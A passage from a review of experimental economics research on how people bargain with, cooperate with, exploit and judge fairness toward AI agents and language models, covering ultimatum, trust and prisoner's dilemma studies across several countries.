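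These participants were more averse to getting less than the other party when that party was an AI rather than a person, and less averse to getting more. Their weaker aversion to getting more agrees with von Schenk and colleagues, whose participants did not mind being ahead of a machine that earned money for nobody. Their stronger aversion to getting less is a problem for the argument from intention, because they punished a program, which can't mean any harm, more than they punished a person, who can. Perhaps people find it galling to come second to a machine, or think the larger share is wasted on it.

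*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) also found that responders in an ultimatum game demanded more from a language model than from a person.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally did not treat human and algorithmic opponents differently. Some of the algorithms imitated human behaviour and others maximised their own gains, but neither the type of algorithm nor receiving an explanation of it made a difference. However, participants were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

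People may also dislike bargaining with machines yet respond to a machine's offer as they would to a person's. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders among their 480 participants choose what kind of opponent to face. Fu and colleagues report that many preferred a human even when this cost them money. An ultimatum game with an assigned opponent can't detect this preference, because the responder can only accept or reject the offer.

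### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

Most of these experiments used a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but in real bargaining people can usually make a counteroffer. Fu and colleagues studied bargaining with counteroffers at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. About 86% of the participants regularly used ChatGPT.

Two players had to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, and if the second player rejected it, the second player made a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, they made a final offer, and if the second player rejected that, both got nothing. Points lost value at each stage. In the second stage, each point was worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second, and in the third stage it was worth 0.36 and 0.16. So if the second player rejected an offer of 40 points and then negotiated an even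 split in the second stage, their 50 points were worth only as much as 20 points in the first stage.

If both players cared only about points, the first player could get away with an opening offer of 16. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- At the third stage, the first player could claim practically all 100 points, which would be worth 36.
- At the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16.
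- At the first stage, the second player should accept anything above 16.

Offers that low were rare. GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening moves. A second player who refused could get at most 40, because all 100 points would be worth only 40 at the second stage. Rejecting the AI agent's usual offer was therefore almost certain to lose the player money, and all players had answered eight questions about the rules before playing.

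Participants played ten rounds, and the software assigned their roles at random each round. Fu and colleagues divided them into three groups of 26 with different opponents and payoff rules. Members of the first group played each other. Those in the second played GPT-5.4 and learned that the model's points would not count toward anyone's pay.

The third group also played against GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50% chance of being paid based on the points an AI agent had won from someone else. Points that one participant conceded could therefore become another participant's money. To avoid hinting at how people should behave, Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings.

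The table shows what people offered each kind of opponent and how they responded to opening offers below 50 points, which Fu and colleagues classified as unfair.

| Opponent | Mean opening offer to it | Unfair offers from it | Accepted | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.7 | 102 | 85.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4; nobody gets its points | 38.2 | 129 | 86.0% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4; its points may pay another participant | 38.3 | 126 | 97.6% | 3 |

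People were slightly less generous to the AI agent. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 opening offers to a person, compared with 9 and 11 of 130 in the two groups that made offers to the AI agent. As responders, however, they accepted unfair offers from people and from the AI agent at almost the same rate. The possibility that someone else would collect the AI agent's points did change their responses.

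"Unfair" is used loosely here. The average offer between people in the ultimatum experiments pooled by Oosterbeek and colleagues was also 40%, so participants were mostly deciding whether to accept an ordinary offer. The experiment gives little evidence of how they would have responded to an offer of 10 points.

The experiment was also small. The human beneficiary effect amounts to 15 fewer rejections, and each person responded to about five opening offers, so three or four people who refused every time could have produced the whole difference. The effect remained statistically significant when Fu and colleagues allowed for repeated decisions by the same person, but the evidence was weaker than it appears from the percentages alone.

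Some other results suggest that people took unfairness from humans more personally. Participants who played against the AI agent reported less anger and disappointment, and those who played against people were more likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers. Rejections between people were also more likely to leave both sides with nothing. This happened in 11 of the 15 rounds in which a person rejected another person's opening offer, but in only 5 of 520 rounds in the two AI groups. GPT-5.4's counteroffers may explain part of the gap, because they gave the human 58 or 59 points on average, while people's counteroffers to each other averaged 27.

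In the second group, all 18 rejections of the AI agent's offers were followed by a counteroffer that would leave the responder with less money than the rejected offer, compared with 11 of 15 rejections between people. This difference is weak evidence that people were angrier at the AI agent, because a responder who rejects an offer of 40 loses money by leaving the other side any points at all. People's offers to each other varied more, so rejecting them could sometimes earn the responder more.

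Although overall acceptance rates were similar for humans and the AI agent, in the last five rounds people were significantly less likely to accept an unfair offer from a human than from the AI agent. Fu and colleagues suggest that with experience people came to see human unfairness as deliberate. Alternatively, people may have learned that GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 and begun to treat this as a fixed price. Acceptance in the AI groups was close to 100% in those rounds, so the comparison is based on very few rejections.

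### Why a human beneficiary can make people more tolerant

People were more tolerant of an AI agent whose points went to a human than of either a human opponent or an AI agent whose points went to nobody. This suggests that they didn't care only about whether a human would lose money, because they would then have treated the first agent much like a human opponent.

This makes sense if people consider both who is to blame for an offer and who loses money if they reject it. If Dana rejects 40 points from another student, the student who made the offer loses the remaining 60. If Dana rejects 40 points from an AI agent that earns for nobody, no other participant loses anything, and Dana can act on a dislike of getting less than the agent. But if another student might collect the agent's points, rejection could cost that student money without punishing anyone responsible for the offer.

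The payoff rule also gave participants less to lose by rejecting an offer, because there was only an even chance that their own points would determine their pay. That should have led to more rejections, so the effect appeared despite this incentive. Sympathy for a bystander is one possible explanation, but some participants may have reasoned that, since everyone's pay might depend on how well an AI agent did, the whole group would be better off if people generally accepted its offers. Most participants understood the payoff rule when asked afterwards, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

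The beneficiary changed people's responses but not their offers. This is harder to explain, especially since von Schenk and colleagues found that people share more with a machine when someone collects its money. Confusion about the rule can't explain the difference, because the same people played both roles. Fu and colleagues point to the first player's strong position. A player who can safely claim about 60 points may be unwilling to give up that advantage for a stranger.

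The size of the possible harm may matter too. Offering 38 instead of 42 takes four points from the other side, while a rejection can take 60. People who don't mind taking slightly more than their share from a stranger may still be reluctant to destroy most of the stranger's earnings.

The effect of a human beneficiary in the experiment by Ozkes and colleagues looks similar, but it may not be the same. Proposers can give up money by offering more, and responders by rejecting an offer. More generous offers would fit the idea that people want to protect the beneficiary, but more rejections would contradict it, because a rejection takes money away from a human.

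### What people think others would approve of

Niszczota and Antoniou used norm elicitation to find out which choices people consider socially appropriate. Their two experiments, with representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, included 2,658 people after exclusions. In each case a human had handed the decision to a language model, so someone stood to gain or lose from the model's choice.

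In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. They rated the even split as the most appropriate whether a human or a language model made the division. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions, including the even one, as less appropriate when a language model made them. The gap was widest around the even split and disappeared when the recipient got £8 or more.

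If people disapprove of a language model that keeps too much, it would be natural for them to approve of rejecting its low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this in the second experiment, where 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The abstract says simply that it is more appropriate for a person to reject offers from machines than from humans. The ratings for each offer are more surprising:

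- For offers of 0 to 3 out of 10, ratings hardly depended on who made the offer. If anything, rejecting an offer of nothing seemed slightly less appropriate when it came from a language model, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- For offers of 4 or 5, rejecting the language model seemed slightly more appropriate, but again the difference was not significant.
- For offers of 6 to 10, rejecting the language model seemed significantly more appropriate, and the difference grew with the offer, from 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

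So the overall result comes from generous offers, the reverse of what Niszczota and Antoniou predicted. The differences are also small. One step on the four-point answer scale, such as from "somewhat" to "very" appropriate, equals 0.67, so the largest difference is only about a quarter of a step.

Niszczota and Antoniou think people were concerned for the person the language model was acting for. If it offers 8 out of 10, that person is left with 2 because of a decision they did not make. The same concern could explain why people did not approve more of rejecting its low offers, since a rejection would punish the person who had delegated the decision. The ratings also fit another possible explanation, that respondents saw a very generous offer from a language model as a mistake and thought it wrong to profit from one.

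People also seemed willing to let a language model act as the responder and reject unfair offers on someone's behalf, though they were less comfortable with it dividing the money. They judged its rejections about as appropriate as a human's, with no significant difference for any of the 11 offers.

### Where the disagreements come from

People's emotional reactions to unfair offers from AI do not neatly match how advanced the AI is. Fu and colleagues used a more capable system than Borthakur and colleagues did, yet their participants were less angry with it than with people. The proposer that upset participants in the experiment by Borthakur and colleagues was one that Niszczota and Antoniou describe as unsophisticated. These results complicate the idea that people have started to see intentions in AI since the 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, and Niszczota and Antoniou's suggestion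 that unfair offers from advanced AI may no longer be free of emotional consequences.

The size of the offer probably explains more. Many responders refuse 10% from a person, so they could be much more lenient with a machine, but few people reject 40% from anyone. Fu and colleagues could therefore have found almost no difference between humans and GPT-5.4 even if people generally judge a machine's low offers less harshly.

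When a game is repeated, people may also reject an offer in the hope of getting better ones later. Vijayakumar and colleagues used a single round partly to rule this out. Borthakur and colleagues ran a repeated game. GPT-5.4 kept no memory between rounds, but participants did not see its instructions and may have thought that rejecting bad offers could teach it to make better ones. If so, some of their early rejections may have been experiments, which they gave up when the next offer was again 40.

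Who gains from the machine's earnings could also help explain why two studies had different results for generous offers. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were less likely to reject these offers from an AI, while Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered rejecting them more appropriate when they came from an AI. Accepting 8 out of 10 from a machine leaves someone with only 2 if the machine is acting for a person, but otherwise harms no one. Participants in the first study may have had no particular person in mind, whereas the instructions in the second described one. The studies also differ in other ways, since the first measured choices in a repeated game and the second measured opinions about a single offer.

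Responses to an unfair offer may also depend on whether the human beneficiary is responsible for the machine's behaviour. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the beneficiary was another participant who had not chosen the AI agent or influenced its offers. Fu and colleagues also mention that Walmart uses AI chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers. If a supplier rejects a chatbot's low offer, Walmart loses a deal, but Walmart chose to use the chatbot and decides what it should aim for. The supplier can therefore blame Walmart for the offer, so the tolerance that students in Osaka showed toward an AI agent with an innocent beneficiary may not extend to a company's chatbot.

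## Do people repay an AI agent's cooperation or exploit it?

Most people expect an AI agent to cooperate, but they are more likely to exploit its cooperation than a person's. This machine penalty was much smaller in Japan than in the United States, and it was absent with some agents that people can talk to.

### Games with a cooperative partner

People might cooperate less with a machine either because they distrust it and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to make money. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations against each other in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played one game once, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated about as often as human players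 did, and participants read that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

Their trust game was simpler than the usual version. The trustor could end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the trustee. The trustee could then split the points evenly, 70 each, or take 100 and leave the trustor with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs, but both players chose at the same time. They got 70 each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got nothing.

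Two more games changed what people could gain by defecting. In Chicken, a player whose partner cooperates earns 100 points by defecting and 70 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns nothing by defecting and 20 by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, defecting always earns 50 points, while cooperating earns 100 if the other player cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting on a cooperative partner therefore earns more than cooperating in Chicken, but less in the Stag Hunt.

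Karpus and colleagues also designed a game about repaying kindness. Suppose Dana opens by trusting the other player. That player could now end the game and be no worse off, but takes a risk by letting Dana decide how to divide four stars worth 50 cents each. Dana can split them evenly or take all four.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent | Does defecting on a cooperative partner pay? |
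|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustor | 74% | 78% | No |
| Trust game, trustee | 75% | 34% | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | Yes |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | No |
| Kindness game, final choice | 43% | 22% | Yes |

People cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans in every game where they could profit from the other side's cooperation, but not in the two cases where they could not.

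### Exploitation or distrust?

People expected about as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans, so distrust does not appear to explain why they cooperated less with AI agents. Among trustees, 83% predicted that an AI agent would trust them, compared with 79% for a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, 52% expected an AI agent to cooperate and 59% expected a person to, which was not a significant difference. Among those who expected cooperation, 54% cooperated with the AI agent, compared with 71% with the person.

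Trustees provide the most direct evidence because they know that the trustor has already cooperated, so they have nothing left to distrust. Trustors, who do take a risk, treated humans and AI agents alike. *Trust in humans and robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2019), which reports an earlier trust game, also found that people invested similar amounts in humans and robots, although their social emotions about the outcome differed.

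In Chicken, a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, earning 20 points instead of none. Distrust of AI agents should therefore have made people cooperate more with them than with humans, but people cooperated less.

People might also defect because they want to beat a machine, even if they earn less themselves. In the Stag Hunt, someone who expects the other player to cooperate can finish ahead by defecting, but gives up 50 points to do so. Karpus and colleagues found no significant machine penalty in this game and concluded that rivalry was not the main cause. This is the weakest part of their argument, because with about 100 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference as large as the six-percentage-point gap they observed. A much larger experiment with ChatGPT, described below, also found a six-point gap in a Stag Hunt, and that gap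 was statistically clear. Some distrust or rivalry may therefore exist alongside exploitation, but the six-point gap is small compared with the 41-point gap among trustees.

It is not obvious that trustees exploited anyone when they took an AI agent's points. A person whose trustee took all 100 points lost $1.40, but no other participant lost money when a trustee took them from an AI agent, because nobody collected the agent's points. The large gap among trustees is therefore what one would expect, given that von Schenk and colleagues found almost no generosity toward machines without a human beneficiary.

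Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in four further experiments with 636 people, half of whom learned that the AI agent earned money for the institution it represented. Trustees still exploited the agent. In the game Chicken, people cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute to less exploitation, more caution and a greater willingness to cooperate with anyone during the COVID-19 pandemic. They acknowledge that earning money for an institution differs from earning it for a particular person. A participant who would hesitate to take $1.40 from a stranger may not care whether a research institution gets it.

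### The United States and Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan to find out whether people there treat machines the same way (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). They translated the instructions, set comparable payments and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who played the same two games in the earlier study.

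Japanese trustees cooperated with a human 66% of the time and with an AI agent 56% of the time, compared with 75% and 34% for American trustees. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about as often with a human (41%) as with an AI agent (42%). Cooperation between humans did not differ significantly between the countries, so the countries differed mainly in how people treated AI agents.

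After the game, Karpus and colleagues asked participants to rate six emotions from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Among those who had defected on a cooperative AI agent, Japanese participants rated their guilt at 2.5 on average and Americans at 0.7. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human, at 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty in both cases. Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment after exploiting an AI agent. Still, most were pleased with the outcome, and they rated their happiness at 5.1, not far below the Americans' 5.7.

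Stronger guilt may explain why fewer people in Japan exploited the AI agents, but the ratings can't show this. Participants gave them after playing, and the comparison leaves out everyone who cooperated, including those who may have done so because exploiting the agent would have made them feel terrible. Karpus and colleagues present the link as a correlation. They also suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to imagine a human who gains or loses from the machine's performance. If so, they might be considering a person the instructions never mentioned.

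The paper's abstract describes exploitation of AI agents as absent in Japan, which overstates the evidence. Among Japanese trustees and those prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation, taken together, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI agent. That eight-point gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. A safer conclusion is that the machine penalty is smaller in Japan, at least in the trust game. The difference between the countries was clear in that game but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone. The two samples also came from different online labour markets at different times, so nationality was not the only difference between them.

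Karpus and colleagues suggest that if these results carry over to traffic, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, because drivers in Tokyo will be less inclined to push ahead of them. But a taxi often carries a passenger who loses time when another driver cuts in, whereas no one benefited from what the AI agents earned in these games. The games may therefore overstate how badly drivers would treat driverless taxis.

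### When the agent decides for another person

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision. The other player was also a human participant and still received the resulting money. Another 647 people tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's, and mostly could not when they saw the decisions without the reasons behind them.

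The five games were the ultimatum game, a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a coordination game in which both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. In most treatments, participants made each decision twice, once in case the other person was deciding and once in case ChatGPT was.

| Decision | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
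|---|---|---|
| Trustors who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount trustees returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues suggest a general lack of trust as the most natural explanation, though they stress that their experiment cannot identify the cause. The coordination game supports this explanation because nobody can gain in it by exploiting the other player. People who moved away from the most commonly chosen planet were therefore probably unsure what ChatGPT would pick.

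But distrust cannot explain why trustees returned less, because they were deciding what to do if the other side had already trusted them. They returned less to a person simply because ChatGPT had made that person's decision. Participants also said afterwards that they cared less about equality when the AI decided for someone. Both explanations seem to be right, with the importance of each depending on the game.

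Some of the distrust was also reasonable, because ChatGPT often returned little as a trustee. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it always cooperated, so people who defected to protect themselves did not need that protection.

People who had used ChatGPT before reacted about as negatively as those who had not. In some treatments, the beneficiary first answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, so that ChatGPT could decide more like them. This made no detectable difference to how others treated the beneficiary.

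Whether the beneficiary chose to delegate to ChatGPT may have mattered a little. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they raised the players' payoffs. The index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when a random draw gave ChatGPT the decision. The gap was twice as large when the beneficiary had chosen to delegate, with 0.71 for people who decided for themselves and 0.63 for ChatGPT. However, a separate measure of prosocial behaviour toward ChatGPT was not significantly lower when the delegation was deliberate, so there is no clear sign that people punished others for delegating.

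In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) also studied an agent acting on behalf of a person, but in a laboratory. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. When the game was repeated for a limited number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. People were more likely to defect while expecting cooperation when their partner was an artificial agent, even though the person it represented stood to lose money.

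Repetition may matter because someone who expects a program to keep cooperating can take advantage of it several times, but might expect a person to lose patience after the first defection. This is a guess, and it does not explain why Karpus and colleagues found a clear penalty in one-shot games. That could be because most of their experiments had no human beneficiary.

### Does a human beneficiary restore generosity?

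The last two experiments are compatible with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people share much more with a machine when someone collects its earnings. In that study, people were still about six percentage points less generous toward a machine with a human beneficiary than toward a person. Dvorak and colleagues found similar gaps of six and seven points in the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

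Neither Dvorak and colleagues nor Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues included a treatment in which nobody collected the agent's earnings. Their experiments can show that a penalty persists when an agent works for someone, but not how much larger it would have been if the agent had worked for no one.

Cooperation can also cost more than people are willing to pay to benefit the person a machine earns for. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, cooperating with a cooperative partner costs a player 30 points and gives the partner 70, which is equivalent to paying 43p for every £1 given. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would pay up to 53p per £1 when the other party is a person, 32p when it is a machine earning for an uninvolved person, and at most 5p when it is a machine earning for nobody. By these estimates, the average participant would pay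 43p for a person but not for either machine, even though having a human beneficiary raises the limit for a machine at least sixfold.

These estimates are only a rough guide to other games, because people differ widely. In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the price was 75p per £1, and about half of the participants cooperated anyway.

Cooperating also differs from sharing because a player in a prisoner's dilemma needs to predict what the machine will do, while the person dividing the money in a dictator game does not. A human beneficiary gives people a reason to care about the machine's earnings but doesn't make its behaviour easier to predict. This could be why a beneficiary helps more when people are only dividing money.

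### When people don't know who is deciding

Many people will be unsure whether they are dealing with an AI agent. Dvorak and colleagues studied this uncertainty by letting some participants secretly delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. These participants delegated 41% of their decisions, and others generally expected them to. Yet people facing a partner who might have delegated were as fair, trusting and cooperative as they were toward someone they knew to be human.

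This was more generous than their beliefs would suggest. If people had acted on a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, the payoff index would have been about 0.67, between the 0.69 for humans and the 0.65 for ChatGPT, but it was 0.71. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people in doubt behave as if their partner were human.

The wording of the task might also have contributed. Participants made a single decision when the use of ChatGPT was secret, but when it was disclosed, they decided side by side how to treat a person and how to treat ChatGPT. This may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. An experiment in which each person faced only one known type of partner would show how much of the gap depends on this side-by-side comparison.

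*Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) found that uncertainty about whether others are using AI can reduce cooperation. Participants played a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. People who could not use AI themselves contributed less when they knew that the others might consult it. They also felt more distant from these group members and thought lower contributions were appropriate.

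Two differences could explain why the studies conflict. The other players in Kube's study still made their own decisions, so participants were reacting to humans who might have had advice from an AI. Participants' own access to AI also differed. Those in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues could delegate their decisions at other points, while Kube's participants lacked an option that the other players had and may have resented that advantage more than the AI.

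### Agents that talk, and sometimes refuse to cooperate

In most of these experiments, people could not discuss the game with the agent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, let 1,152 students in three Chinese cities exchange messages with their partner before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas. The students met a new partner in every round. Some played with humans, while others played with agents based on the language model GPT-4, which had one of three personas:

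- Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result, and nearly always cooperated.
- Selfish agents aimed for the best result for themselves, and mostly defected.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own. They usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise to do so.

The students knew whether their partners were machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less with selfish agents. More surprisingly, they also cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, even though these were the most generous and the fair agents did not always cooperate.

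Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents behave more like people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. They also paid students for correctly guessing how often others in the same treatment had cooperated. Students who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Among those who played with cooperative agents, some expected others to repay the agents' cooperation and some expected others to exploit it. But students guessed after playing, so they may have assumed that others had acted as they had.

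Wang and colleagues also found that students cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. The researchers describe this relationship as correlational, and it combines data from three personas that differed in what they wrote as well as in what they did. It therefore does not show that making an agent break a few promises would increase cooperation.

Students agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with one another, but they broke more of their promises to the agents, so the overall cooperation rates were similar. People may therefore find it easier to betray an agent, even one that overcomes the machine penalty.

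It is also unclear how much of the students' reaction to cooperative agents depended on the agents being machines. In a second set of treatments, students knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine, and the main results were the same. This suggests that the students were reacting at least partly to the agents' unconditional cooperation. People might also exploit a human who always cooperates, but the experiment did not include such humans for comparison.

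Whatever the reason, the result supports Karpus and colleagues' warning that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers tell them it will always be benevolent. The result also makes the findings from Japan harder to explain as a general difference between East Asia and the West.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people at two British universities played seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end.

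Without conversation, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. Another group chatted with a human partner before every round and cooperated about eight percentage points less than people did with the AI. That difference was borderline significant and faded in later matches, but it was the opposite of the machine penalty.

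Older studies found similar results. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60 to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Anwar and Georgalos also cite experiments from 2018 in which even simple, pre-written messages from a machine roughly doubled mutual cooperation.

High cooperation in a repeated game is weak evidence of fairness, though, because cooperating can earn a player more. GPT-5.2 usually started by cooperating and answered defection with defection. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37. Over five rounds against a partner that retaliates in this way, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points, while someone who always defects can expect 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in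 each of the other four). Even a completely selfish player should therefore cooperate once they believe the AI will too, and a chat may be enough to convince them. In Wang and colleagues' one-off games, by contrast, defecting always earned more from that partner, so students who cooperated were giving something up.

Players are also more tempted to exploit a partner when a repeated game has a limited number of rounds, as in the games of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, because the partner cannot retaliate after the last round. This could help explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty in repeated play and Anwar and Georgalos did not.

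The comparison with human partners has weaknesses. People who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and had two minutes to chat before each round, partly because the AI took time to reply, while those who chatted with humans played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. No group played with humans without chatting, so we can't tell whether people cooperated less with the silent AI (49%) than they would have with a silent human, or whether conversation closed that gap.

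Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best described people's choices when they could chat before every round. Against a human, 40% played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against the AI, tit-for-tat was the best fit for nobody, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% against a human. The researchers caution that when nearly everyone cooperates, there are few chances to see how people would respond to a defection, and the AI gave them especially few. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

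## What do people judge fair when their own money is not at stake?

People who give an AI agent only a small gift or take its points make money for themselves. They may think the agent is owed very little, or they may want the money and find it easy to take from a machine. Spectators have no money to gain, and neither does the designer of the research institute's scheduler.

There is much less evidence from spectators. In two experiments, adult spectators treated AI agents much as people treat one another. Children who compared a robot with another child treated the two differently, and the difference was largest among older children. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would pay to protect an AI agent from unfair treatment.

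### Taking self-interest out

*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) uses the standard method for studying spectators. Workers compete in pairs on a five-minute encryption task, with $6 for the winner and nothing for the loser. MBA students then decide each worker's final earnings.

Another method is to ask people before they know their own position. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, participants divided an imaginary 105 Polish zloty among three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets. The participants would soon decode one, two or four sheets themselves, but did not yet know how many, so they couldn't favour their own position.

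People may have less reason to care about fairness when their own interests are not at stake. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) compared ways of dividing work between a person and several robots, and suggests that fairness matters more to people who play with the robots than to people who only watch. A division counted as fair if the human had an equal share of the work, however unevenly the rest was split among the robots.

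### Favouring an agent that agrees

In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) studied whether people with no stake are more biased against AI agents than against humans. They showed 500 people in the United States clouds of dots for a second and a half and asked whether there were more or fewer dots than a given number. Participants then awarded points to another party that had supposedly done the same task. About half thought the other party was a person, and the rest thought it was an AI agent.

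Participants chose from fixed combinations of points. Each combination specified how many points the other party would get if its answer matched the participant's, and how many if its answer was the opposite.

The participants' own earnings were not at stake. Everyone received $2.30, and the researchers explained that participants would never award points to themselves. The researchers also said the points would determine how much money the other party received, but there was no other party.

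People favoured a recipient that agreed with them about as much when it was an AI agent as when it was a human. Zhuang and colleagues measured this favouritism on three scales from −12 to 12, where zero means agreement made no difference. The averages for the AI agent were 3.5, 3.0 and 1.3. The estimated effect of facing an AI agent instead of a human was 0.05 points, with an uncertainty interval from about −0.5 to 0.6. The researchers had expected more favouritism in the AI group because many people distrust algorithms, but people's trust in AI and familiarity with it were unrelated to how they awarded points.

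People may still have given humans and AI agents different amounts. Suppose Dana gives a person 12 points for agreeing and 8 for disagreeing, but gives an AI agent 7 and 3. Dana favours agreement by four points in both cases, although the AI agent gets much less. Zhuang and colleagues report how much more people gave for agreement than for disagreement, but not the totals. Their participants also never had to choose between a human and an AI agent, as a scheduler must when there are too few hours for both.

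Participants may also have seen agreement as a sign of accuracy. Someone who thinks there were more than 50 dots will probably think "fewer" is the wrong answer, and rewarding a correct answer makes as much sense for an AI agent as for a person. Accuracy can't fully explain favouritism between humans, though. Zhuang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people favoured someone who had the same coin-toss result as they did. Repeating that experiment with an AI agent would show whether people also favour a machine when all they share is a chance result.

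The study gave participants little reason to think about what an AI agent is. The instructions for the two groups differed only in whether they mentioned a human or an AI agent, and the researchers chose not to explain what an AI agent would do with money. After the experiment, 32 participants said they doubted the other party existed or questioned the idea of paying an AI. Excluding them did not change the result. However, every participant had told the recruitment platform they were comfortable with experiments involving deception, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

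### Helping an agent that someone has excluded

*Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings* (Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk, 2024) tested how people respond when another person treats an AI agent unfairly. The 244 participants played Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, with a human and an AI agent. In some games, the human threw the ball to the agent a fair number of times. In others, the human threw it only to the participant (Brogan, *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*).

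When the human excluded the agent, participants tended to throw the ball to the agent more often and felt more sympathy for it, but they did not think worse of the human. In earlier experiments with human victims, people tended to compensate the victim and to dislike the person responsible.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people automatically include an AI agent but, on reflection, do not regard it as comparable to a human. This is compatible with Dev's finding that people treated robots like rocks when giving cost real money. A throw in Cyberball costs nothing, so participants had no reason to consider whether the rule about including everyone applied to a machine.

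Participants might also have thrown to the agent more just because they wanted all three players to get the ball equally often, without thinking that the agent minded being left out. If the human never passes to the agent, the participant has to throw to it more to even things out. The sympathy ratings suggest that this wasn't the only motive, but participants gave them after the game, when they had already helped the agent.

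The experiment had no human victim, so Zhou and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on humans. The evidence that people helped the agent as they would help a person is therefore weaker than if one experiment had tested both.

The lack of blame is perhaps the most informative result. In the ultimatum experiments, people may have been less angry with a machine because it had no intentions. Here a human excluded the AI, seemingly on purpose, yet participants did not blame that person. People may blame someone only if they believe the victim can be wronged, or they may have thought it natural for a human to prefer playing with another human.

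In a sample aged 18 to 62, younger participants were less likely to compensate the agent. Brogan reports that older participants were more likely to perceive unfairness, so some younger people may have seen no unfairness to correct. Zhou and colleagues found no such effect for any other participant characteristic. If the age difference exists because younger people grew up with AI agents, such compensation should become rarer over time, but it may not if people become more inclined to include others as they age. An experiment at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

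### When a child gets a sticker and a robot doesn't

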